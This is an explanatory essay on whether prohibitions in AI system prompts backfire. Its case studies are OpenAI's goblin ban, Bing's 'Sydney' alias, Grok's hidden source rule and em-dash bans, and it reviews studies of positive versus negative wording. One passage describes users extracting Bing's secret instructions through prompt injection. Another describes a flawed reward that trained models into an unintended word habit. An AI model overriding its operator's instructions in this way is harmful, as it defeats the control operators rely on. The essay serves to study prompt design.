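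OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows that the habit is older than the instruction, although anyone who found the instruction first could reasonably suspect that it was responsible. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and use of "gremlin" rose by 52 percent. OpenAI eventually traced this to "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose. Nerdy produced only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, so its responses contained, on average, nearly 80 times as many mentions as other responses.

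In the Nerdy system prompt, OpenAI asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The published part of the prompt doesn't mention creatures. The creatures came from reinforcement learning, where a reward meant to encourage the personality unintentionally favoured answers that mentioned them. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without either word.

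The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. As goblin mentions rose in training samples with the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI thinks that some of the model's answers containing goblins became examples for later training, which reinforced the habit. It retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. Employees noticed the goblins immediately when they tried that model in Codex, so OpenAI added the prohibition to reduce them.

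This order of events rules out the prohibition as the original cause, but it doesn't show whether the prohibition helped. OpenAI's account is compatible with GPT-5.5 mentioning goblins much less because of the prohibition, ignoring it, or mentioning them even more. Gizmodo describes a Google employee's logs in which an agent using GPT-5.5 wrote "goblin" several times in a day, but that agent wasn't Codex, so its messages are poor evidence about the Codex prompt.

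OpenAI published a command that copies Codex's instructions, deletes every line containing the word "goblins" and starts Codex with the rest. This removes both copies of the prohibition, so users can run the same model on the same tasks with and without it. OpenAI gives no results from such a comparison, and no outside researcher seems to have published any.

Trying the command for an afternoon wouldn't show whether the ban makes Codex mention creatures more often. Suppose Codex mentions them in 4 of every 1,000 answers without the ban and 8 of every 1,000 with it. A tester would need nearly 6,000 answers in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that increase. A reduction from 50 per 1,000 to 10 would be easier to detect, requiring about 280 answers in each condition.

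The ban names ogres and pigeons but also covers unnamed "other animals", such as hedgehogs, which allows a second test. If copying makes bans less effective, comparing outputs with and without the line should show that it suppresses named creatures less well than unnamed ones. OpenAI chose most of the named creatures because its models overused them, so a fair comparison would need named and unnamed creatures that are equally common without the ban. Frequency matters because Rana found, in a small open model, that a ban tends to reduce likely words and on average has little effect on unlikely ones.

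Anyone who attempts this should use new tasks rather than old chat logs. People began joking about the instruction as soon as they noticed it, and users asked for a "Goblin Mode". When a user brings up goblins, the model has good reason to mention them.

### Instructions that were supposed to stay secret

In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, now called Copilot, had an instruction not to disclose its internal alias, "Sydney". Users got it to reveal the instruction through prompt injection, which is writing a message that makes a chatbot override its operator's instructions. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* mentions the case as an early example of users exposing a system prompt this way.

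This case is a more plausible example of backfire than the Grok posts or the goblins. A model can reveal a secret alias only if it has the alias from somewhere. If the alias appeared only in the rule, the chance of disclosure without the rule would have been practically zero. Any leak would then be an increase, made possible by naming the alias in the rule. The order to keep it secret may still have prevented many other disclosures.

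If Microsoft also used the alias Sydney elsewhere in the prompt, for instance to tell the chatbot its name, deleting the rule against disclosing the alias would still have left it in the prompt. To measure the rule's effect, we would then need to compare a prompt that names Sydney and forbids disclosure with one that only names it. We can't infer from the leak which prompt would have revealed the name more often. We also can't reliably estimate how often the chatbot would volunteer the name to most users from how it responded to people trying to extract its instructions.

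Lane, Groisman and Ferreira found leaks in people told to keep a secret, so real rebound is worth looking for in chatbots. A researcher could give a chatbot an alias, vary whether the prompt asked for secrecy, and count unprompted disclosures in ordinary conversations. The alias would need to be newly invented, because a current model's training data may include accounts of Sydney.

In February 2025, Grok had a comparable rule that concealed sources rather than a name. Its system prompt included the instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", which was close to a pure prohibition. Fortune (2025) reports that Grok temporarily stopped using such sources, which xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed, so the instruction seems to have worked during that period.

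The instruction failed in another way, by becoming public. When users asked Grok to explain its reasoning about who spread misinformation on X, it disclosed that it had been following the instruction, according to Czopek. Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone, and xAI removed the line. The prohibition had kept the accusation of spreading misinformation out of Grok's answers, but its disclosure publicly tied Musk and Trump to that accusation. An operator might fairly call that a backfire, but the backlash came from people who had read the rule. The prohibition would have counted as a success if measured by how often Grok produced the forbidden content.

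### ChatGPT and the em dash

ChatGPT's overuse of the em dash, the long dash that sets off part of a sentence, was a much more ordinary annoyance. ChatGPT kept using it even when people told it to stop. In November 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this had been fixed. This is the only one of these cases with a published comparison of answers with and without a ban, although the comparison wasn't made in ChatGPT itself.

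In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked models for 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics and counted the em dashes. For four of the models, he compared three prompts: one with no restriction, one that banned markdown (the simple code that models use for headings, lists and bold text), and one that kept that ban and added "Do not use em dashes". The table gives em dashes per 1,000 words.

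| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| Markdown banned | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Em dashes also banned | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The explicit ban didn't backfire in any of the models. It removed just over half of the dashes that the markdown ban had left in GPT-4.1, and about two-thirds in DeepSeek V3. Ten essays per condition is a small sample, and the unrestricted rates differed by up to 1.7 dashes per 1,000 words from those in another of Freeburg's experiments, but the reductions in these two models were larger than that.

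Users still had reason to think the ban did nothing. Even with it, GPT-4.1 produced an em dash about every 260 words, or one or two on a typical page. The published human essays Freeburg examined averaged slightly fewer, at 3.23 per 1,000 words. In essays of about 3,000 words, the model's rate rose to 6.97 per 1,000 words with the ban, compared with 14.03 without it. A user who bans em dashes and then finds twenty in a long essay will conclude that ChatGPT is ignoring the instruction, even though the same request without the ban might have produced forty.

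Freeburg interprets the remaining dashes as a habit from training that overrides the instruction. He argues that models are trained on a lot of markdown, in which dashes mark boundaries, and that later training can strengthen or weaken the tendency to use them in prose. His evidence for the markdown part is indirect, but later training clearly matters. Two of Meta's Llama models used no em dashes, with or without a restriction, while an untuned version of one used a few.

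Claude Opus 4.6 almost stopped using em dashes when the prompt banned only markdown and didn't mention them. In GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, the same indirect instruction left more than half the dashes in place, and naming them helped considerably. These results don't support a general rule for or against naming the unwanted thing.

The experiment is a weak test of copying because "Do not use em dashes" names the character without including it. A model that copied the phrase would write the words "em dashes", not the character. A better test would compare this wording with a ban that includes the character, and with a prompt that contains the character but no instruction to avoid it.

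GPT-5.4, which came out after Altman's announcement, obeyed the ban completely. But even without the ban, it used less than a tenth as many em dashes as GPT-4.1. OpenAI may have made its models better at following the instruction, less likely to use em dashes in general, or both. A researcher would have to test a ban on something the new model still does often to separate these explanations.

### How far a case can go

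The goblin case shows the most common way to misread a prompt that has become public, which is to assume that a ban caused the habit it forbids. Operators usually add a ban after they notice a problem, so chatbots with a strange ban will often have the strange habit too. Imagine 1,000 chatbots, of which ten have a goblin habit. Eight of those ten get a ban, and so do two of the 990 without the habit, as a precaution. Among the ten chatbots with a ban, 80 percent have the habit, compared with about 0.2 percent of the rest. This difference would exist even if every ban had halved how often the chatbot mentioned goblins.

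A dated record can sometimes correct this mistake by showing which came first. It can also show that something is possible, as the Sydney leak did for secrets written into a prompt. But it can't supply a baseline. The em dash experiment had one, and with only a few dozen essays per model it showed that a ban people called useless was removing most of the dashes.

The missing comparisons become harder to make over time. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* found that Grok 3 took a position in at most 8 percent of its first answers about abortion in February 2026. In July, Grok 4.3 took one for 34 percent of strongly liberal users. The audit showed that Grok had changed between releases but not why, and by then nobody outside xAI could query Grok 3. Researchers studying what the prompt of 8 July 2025 did to that model now depend on xAI, which says it ran the ablations at the time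 and could still publish the counts.

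## Prompting advice and tests of positive against negative wording

The usual advice for fixing a prohibition that seems to fail is to replace it with positive phrasing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all give this advice in their developer guides, but none of the guides supports it with measurements, and all three companies also write prohibitions.

### What the companies advise

OpenAI's help page *Best practices for prompt engineering with the OpenAI API*, which has no fixed date, advises developers to say what to do instead of "just saying what not to do". The word "just" implies that the advice allows a prohibition if it comes with an alternative. The page presents its tips as formats the company has found to work well, but gives no figures.

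Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* is also undated, but it covers models as recent as Claude Fable 5.2. Its formatting section recommends replacing "Do not use markdown in your response" with a request for smoothly flowing paragraphs, but gives no reason. A nearby tip says that removing markdown from the prompt can reduce the markdown in the answer, which is closer to the copying account.

Google's white paper *Prompt Engineering* (February 2025) makes the fullest case for positive wording. It claims that "growing research suggests" positive instructions can work better than relying heavily on constraints, but it cites no research at that point. It argues that people also prefer positive instructions, that a constraint can leave it unclear what is allowed, and that constraints in a list can contradict each other. It still recommends constraints for preventing harmful content and for strict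 formats.

None of these guides claims that banning a word makes a model more likely to use it, so their advice isn't evidence that prohibitions backfire, even if the advice is right.

Google's other guides are less firm. *Prompt design strategies* says that developers can tell a model what to do and what not to do, but that examples to follow work better than examples to avoid. It illustrates this with "Don't end haikus with a question", followed by a haiku that ends with a question. A model that copied the haiku would break the rule, so the haiku may cause the problem, rather than the word "don't".

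Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns about the opposite of backfire, in which the model applies a prohibition too broadly. Given the instruction "do not infer", it may stop doing basic arithmetic. The guide suggests instead telling the model to calculate and deduce from the supplied text, then adding a narrower ban on outside information. It also recommends putting negative constraints at the end of a complex prompt, because the model may drop them if they come too early.

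OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends using "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" only for rules without exceptions, such as safety rules and bans on actions that should never happen. For matters of judgement, such as when to search or ask a question, it recommends rules that tell the model how to decide.

### Prohibitions the companies write themselves

Anthropic follows its tip about markdown with a sample prompt that includes "DO NOT use ordered lists" and "NEVER output a series of overly short bullet points". OpenAI's samples tell the model not to invent names or figures, and a Google sample prompt says the model is "forbidden from clarifying, explaining, or expanding terms".

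Prompts in real products also contain prohibitions, such as OpenAI's line about goblins. Liang (2025), in *The Pink Elephant Problem*, quotes Anthropic's system prompt for Claude 4 Opus, which says that Claude "does not claim to be human". Liang considers this a description of behaviour rather than a prohibition. That distinction could matter if a model builds a character from its prompt, but it doesn't make the model less likely to copy the unwanted claim or misread "not", since the sentence still names the claim and negates it.

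The companies' own prompts don't prove that bans work. Outsiders can't tell whether a line remains because it passed a test or because nobody removed it.

Anthropic has reported removing some prohibitions from its prompts. In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026), the company reported cutting more than 80 percent of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. It replaced instructions to write no comments by default and never to write long ones with "Write code that reads like the surrounding code".

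Anthropic says it changed the old rules because they were wrong for some requests and clashed with what users asked for. It does not say that the rules caused more comments. The company also removed examples and repeated instructions, so the result can't isolate the effect of changing negative wording to positive.

### The claim about InstructGPT

Practitioners' posts often make stronger claims than the vendors do. tianpan.co's *When Your Forbidden List Becomes a Recipe* says that models like InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, do measurably worse with a list of forbidden outputs than with an equivalent list of permitted ones. It also says that a ban produces the forbidden thing "sometimes 3% of the time". The post gives no source for either claim.

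The post's reading list begins with Liang's article, which doesn't mention InstructGPT. Liang relies on Anthropic's advice and on complaints from Reddit users, and admits that the complaints are anecdotal. One user got better results by replacing "do not make new versions" with an instruction to update the current files. *Negative Prompts Are Code Smells* (tianpan.co, 2026) also lists Liang's article, along with the pink elephant study by Castricato and colleagues, in which the prohibition worked fairly well on GPT-4.

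The claim most likely comes from *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, which tested InstructGPT. Jang, Ye and Seo gave models nine tasks with both ordinary and negated instructions. The models included OPT and GPT-3 in sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Larger models did worse on the negated prompts, and all the models scored far below people when results for both kinds of prompt were averaged.

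That study tested whether a model can carry out a negated task. It didn't give models lists of forbidden outputs or compare such lists with lists of permitted ones. Its models are also too old to be a good guide to current chatbots.

### Tests on current models

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, ran a closer test. They asked models 100 short questions, required answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and varied the wording of that requirement. Each model answered each version three times, and a program counted every word of the output. The table gives the results for eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

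| Wording, where N is the number of words | Answers with the right length |
|---|---|
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" | 50.1% |
| "Answer using exactly N words" | 49.5% |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words" | 46.9% |
| "Never use more or fewer than N words" | 40.8% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words" | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N" | 28.9% |

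The ordinary bans lowered performance by 9 or 10 percentage points. But a general weakness in handling negation doesn't easily explain the top row. If the models had missed the "do not" in that sentence, it would have become an instruction to get the length wrong, yet they did as well as with the positive version.

Zhan and colleagues also tried other positive wordings on nine of the models. "Answer using exactly N words" worked 54.9 percent of the time, a longer positive sentence worked 48.2 percent, and one that put the number later worked 36.7 percent. The worst wording in the table scored 33.8 percent on the same models, so an awkward positive sentence can reduce compliance almost as much as an awkward negative one. Wording also affected whether models obeyed a rule about data format, but in a different direction.

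*Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents, which write and run code with little supervision. Developers give these agents standing instructions in a file, often called AGENTS.md. For 86 programming tasks, the researchers added a rule to the end of this file requiring the comment "# @tracked" on every function the agent wrote or changed. They worded the rule as a direct instruction, an instruction with a reason, a condition ("If you add or modify a Python function...") and a prohibition ("Never add or modify a Python function without..."). A session counted as compliant only if every such function had the comment.

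| Model | Direct | With a reason | Condition | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

For Claude Sonnet 5, the prohibition worked less than a quarter as often as the direct instruction. For the more capable Opus 5, the difference was not statistically significant. The two open models mostly failed to follow the rule however it was worded. They ran in different software from the Claude models, which may partly explain this.

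Tsuchida and colleagues used only one sentence for each style, so they can't separate the effect of prohibition from the effect of clumsy wording. Their prohibition, "Never add a function without the comment", contains two negatives, whereas most real bans, such as "never commit credentials", contain one.

In both experiments, the prompt names something the operator wants, either a number of words or a comment, so copying it would help the model comply. The results are good evidence that some negative sentences work badly as instructions, but they can't show whether naming an unwanted thing makes the model more likely to produce it.

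When a model is told to play a person with a certain trait, the trait can spread to answers it shouldn't affect. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) tested several instructions for stopping this on two commercial models, and looked at 31 combinations of model, task and persona where the spread was clear. An instruction specifying where the trait applied and how to answer elsewhere contained the spread in most of these combinations, while a bare prohibition contained it in only a few.

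This supports telling the model what to do instead. But the positive instruction also contained more information than the prohibition, and that extra information, not the positive wording, may be why it worked better.

### The extra detail in positive phrasing

The guides' own examples have the same problem. OpenAI's "less effective" prompt for a customer service agent says "DO NOT ASK USERNAME OR PASSWORD. DO NOT REPEAT." The "better" version replaces these nine words with about 40, telling the agent to diagnose the problem, suggest a solution and refer the customer to a particular help article. It still names usernames and passwords and tells the agent to refrain from asking for them, so any improvement can't come from leaving out the forbidden words.

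*Prompt Engineering* contrasts "Do not list video game names" with an instruction to discuss only the console, its maker, the year and total sales. The ban rules out only game names, so the model can still write about anything else. The positive instruction limits the model to four topics, which also rules out prices, reviews and anything else the prompt's writer forgot to ban.

To separate these effects, a researcher has to give every version the same detail and vary only whether it names the forbidden thing and whether its wording is positive or negative. The table shows this design with the invented hotel descriptions. Its percentages, also invented, are how often bedbugs appear.

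| | Bedbugs named | Bedbugs not named |
|---|---|---|
| Negative wording | "Don't write about anything except the rooms, food and location. Don't mention bedbugs." (2.0%) | "Don't write about anything except the rooms, food and location." (1.0%) |
| Positive wording | "Write only about the rooms, food and location. Save bedbugs for the maintenance log." (1.8%) | "Write only about the rooms, food and location." (0.8%) |

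The effect of naming is the average difference between the columns, and the effect of negative wording is the average difference between the rows:

naming = ½ · [(2.0 − 1.0) + (1.8 − 0.8)] = 1.0 percentage point

negative wording = ½ · [(2.0 − 1.8) + (1.0 − 0.8)] = 0.2 percentage points

Suppose bedbugs appeared in 6 percent of descriptions under the original instruction, "Don't mention bedbugs", and in 0.8 percent after an operator switched to "Write only about the rooms, food and location". Most of that 5.2-point drop would come from the added detail, since adding the list of subjects to the ban would have lowered the rate to 2 percent. Not naming bedbugs would account for another 1 point and the positive wording for only 0.2. An operator who compared only the two instructions would see the whole drop and conclude that positive phrasing works.

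An 80 percent chance of detecting the naming effect in this example would require roughly 1,100 answers to each of the four prompts. The prompts that don't name bedbugs should also include a harmless second sentence, since Zhan and colleagues found that a longer instruction can work less well.

No published study seems to have made this full comparison. Zhan et al. and Tsuchida et al. varied the wording but named the same thing every time, and the vendors' examples change several things at once.

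### Rewriting a ban

"Don't use jargon" is easy to rewrite because jargon has a ready opposite in plain language. The prompt could say "Use everyday words, and explain any technical term the first time it appears." Mayo, Schul and Burnstein's experiments suggest that people handle negations that have a ready opposite well, and copying shouldn't be a problem, since a model can repeat the word "jargon" without using any jargon. The main benefit of the rewrite is therefore that it tells the model what to do when it can't avoid a technical term.

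"Don't be woke" is harder because the author has to decide what it means. One person wants the chatbot to stop adding moral advice, another wants conservative arguments presented fairly, and a third wants it to take the conservative side. These call for different prompts. An operator who wants balance might write:

"When people disagree about a political question because of their values, give each side's best arguments in terms its supporters would accept. When the question is about facts, follow the evidence, whichever side it favours. Answer questions on other subjects as usual."

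The model must still decide which questions are about values, and the operator may find that harder to agree on than the original slogan. But the disagreement is now visible, and a tester can check answers against the instruction. The last sentence gives the model a default for unrelated subjects, as does the more successful instruction in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*. If "don't be woke" implies a persona that spreads to other topics, a default might limit the spread, although nobody has tested that for political instructions.

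"Never delete the database" should probably stay a prohibition. The positive wording "Keep the data safe" allows an agent to delete a damaged database in order to restore it from a backup that may turn out to be missing. "Only read from the database" is precise, but an agent that has to update customers' orders can't follow it. The operator needs to rule out one act while allowing many similar ones, and the clearest way to do that is to name the act.

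OpenAI's advice reserves "NEVER" for actions such as deleting a database, and Anthropic's sample prompt for cautious agents lists deleting files and dropping database tables among the actions that need a person's approval. A good rule against deleting a database would keep the ban and add what to do instead: "Never delete the database. If a task seems to require it, stop and ask."

A ban on deleting a database could still backfire unnoticed, because an agent is very unlikely to delete one anyway. If the ban raised the chance from 1 in 10,000 tasks to 3 in 10,000, ordinary testing wouldn't reveal the increase, and one deletion could be a disaster. Even without the ban, 1 in 10,000 may be too many, so it is better to give the agent an account that doesn't have permission to delete the database. The wording of the prompt then matters much less.

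Anthropic recommends a similar arrangement for payments. It supplies a paragraph that tells the model never to send money, but warns that the paragraph "guides Claude and doesn't enforce anything". If an agent must never pay, Anthropic advises the operator to give it a tool that can request payments but none that can make them.

### Other ways to prevent unwanted output

An operator who wants to avoid naming a word can ban a category instead, such as "pests" for bedbugs. This should reduce copying of the exact word, but Ramnauth and Scassellati found that a description alone still activates the banned concept inside the model. A broad category can also rule out too much, as "do not infer" did for Gemini. Banning "pests" might stop the model from mentioning that a hotel's windows have mosquito screens.

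Naming a category has an advantage over listing examples when the model would otherwise switch to another example. In its sample prompt for designing websites, Anthropic tells Claude to avoid overused fonts such as Arial and Inter, and warns that it still tends to settle on other common fonts, such as Space Grotesk. Adding each new favourite to the list would quite possibly lead Claude to another. Asking for fonts that suit the company would deal with the cause.

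Giving a reason may help, but not reliably. Anthropic suggests expanding "NEVER use ellipses" to explain that a text-to-speech program will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. A model could then infer that it should avoid other unpronounceable symbols. The expanded version still includes "never use ellipses", so Anthropic is recommending a better prohibition, not a positive instruction.

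In Tsuchida and colleagues' experiment, the reason given was that an audit system needed the comment to find functions an agent had changed. Adding this reason to the direct instruction made almost no difference to Claude Opus 5's compliance, raised gpt-oss-120b's by 14 percentage points and lowered Claude Sonnet 5's by 22. The instruction was positive, so these results don't test whether a reason makes a ban less suggestive.

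Filtering the output avoids the problem of naming forbidden words, because the list stays out of the prompt. tianpan.co recommends moving bans out of the prompt wherever a program can check them. This also keeps the list from people who extract system prompts and could use it to learn what the operator fears. Rana suggests filtering for words the model is very likely to produce, since bans on those words fail most often.

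When a filter finds a forbidden word, it can sometimes delete the offending text, as Anthropic suggests for stock openings like "Here is the requested summary". Otherwise, the software can ask the model to try again. Rana found a violation rate of 44 percent for the most likely words. If each attempt failed independently at that rate, three attempts in a row would fail about 9 percent of the time. But some prompts fail far more often than others, so retrying will hardly help with the worst ones.

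Simple filters also make mistakes. A filter that searches for "bedbugs" misses "insects in the mattress" and blocks an honest answer to a guest who asks whether the hotel has bedbugs. A second model that judges the meaning of each answer could handle both cases, but it costs more and also makes errors.

The simplest remedy is to leave out bans on things the model was unlikely to do. In Rana's experiment, bans on unlikely words had no benefit on average, and a habit that needed a ban in one model may be gone in the next. Claude Fable 5.1 already uses less formatting than earlier models, so Anthropic advises removing its long formatting instruction, which can suppress structure that an answer needs. Bans on rare but serious actions are an exception. Even if Anthropic's coding evaluations show no loss from a shorter prompt, they may be too small to detect an agent that deletes files once in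 10,000 tasks.

A post on tianpan.co proposes removing bans one at a time and counting how often the forbidden output appears with and without each one, to find out which are useless. It predicts that most bans will have no measurable effect, but reports no results. The method is sound as long as the counts are large enough and no ban is repeated in the prompt. The Codex prompt included its ban on goblins twice, so deleting either copy might have changed nothing even if the two together had an effect.
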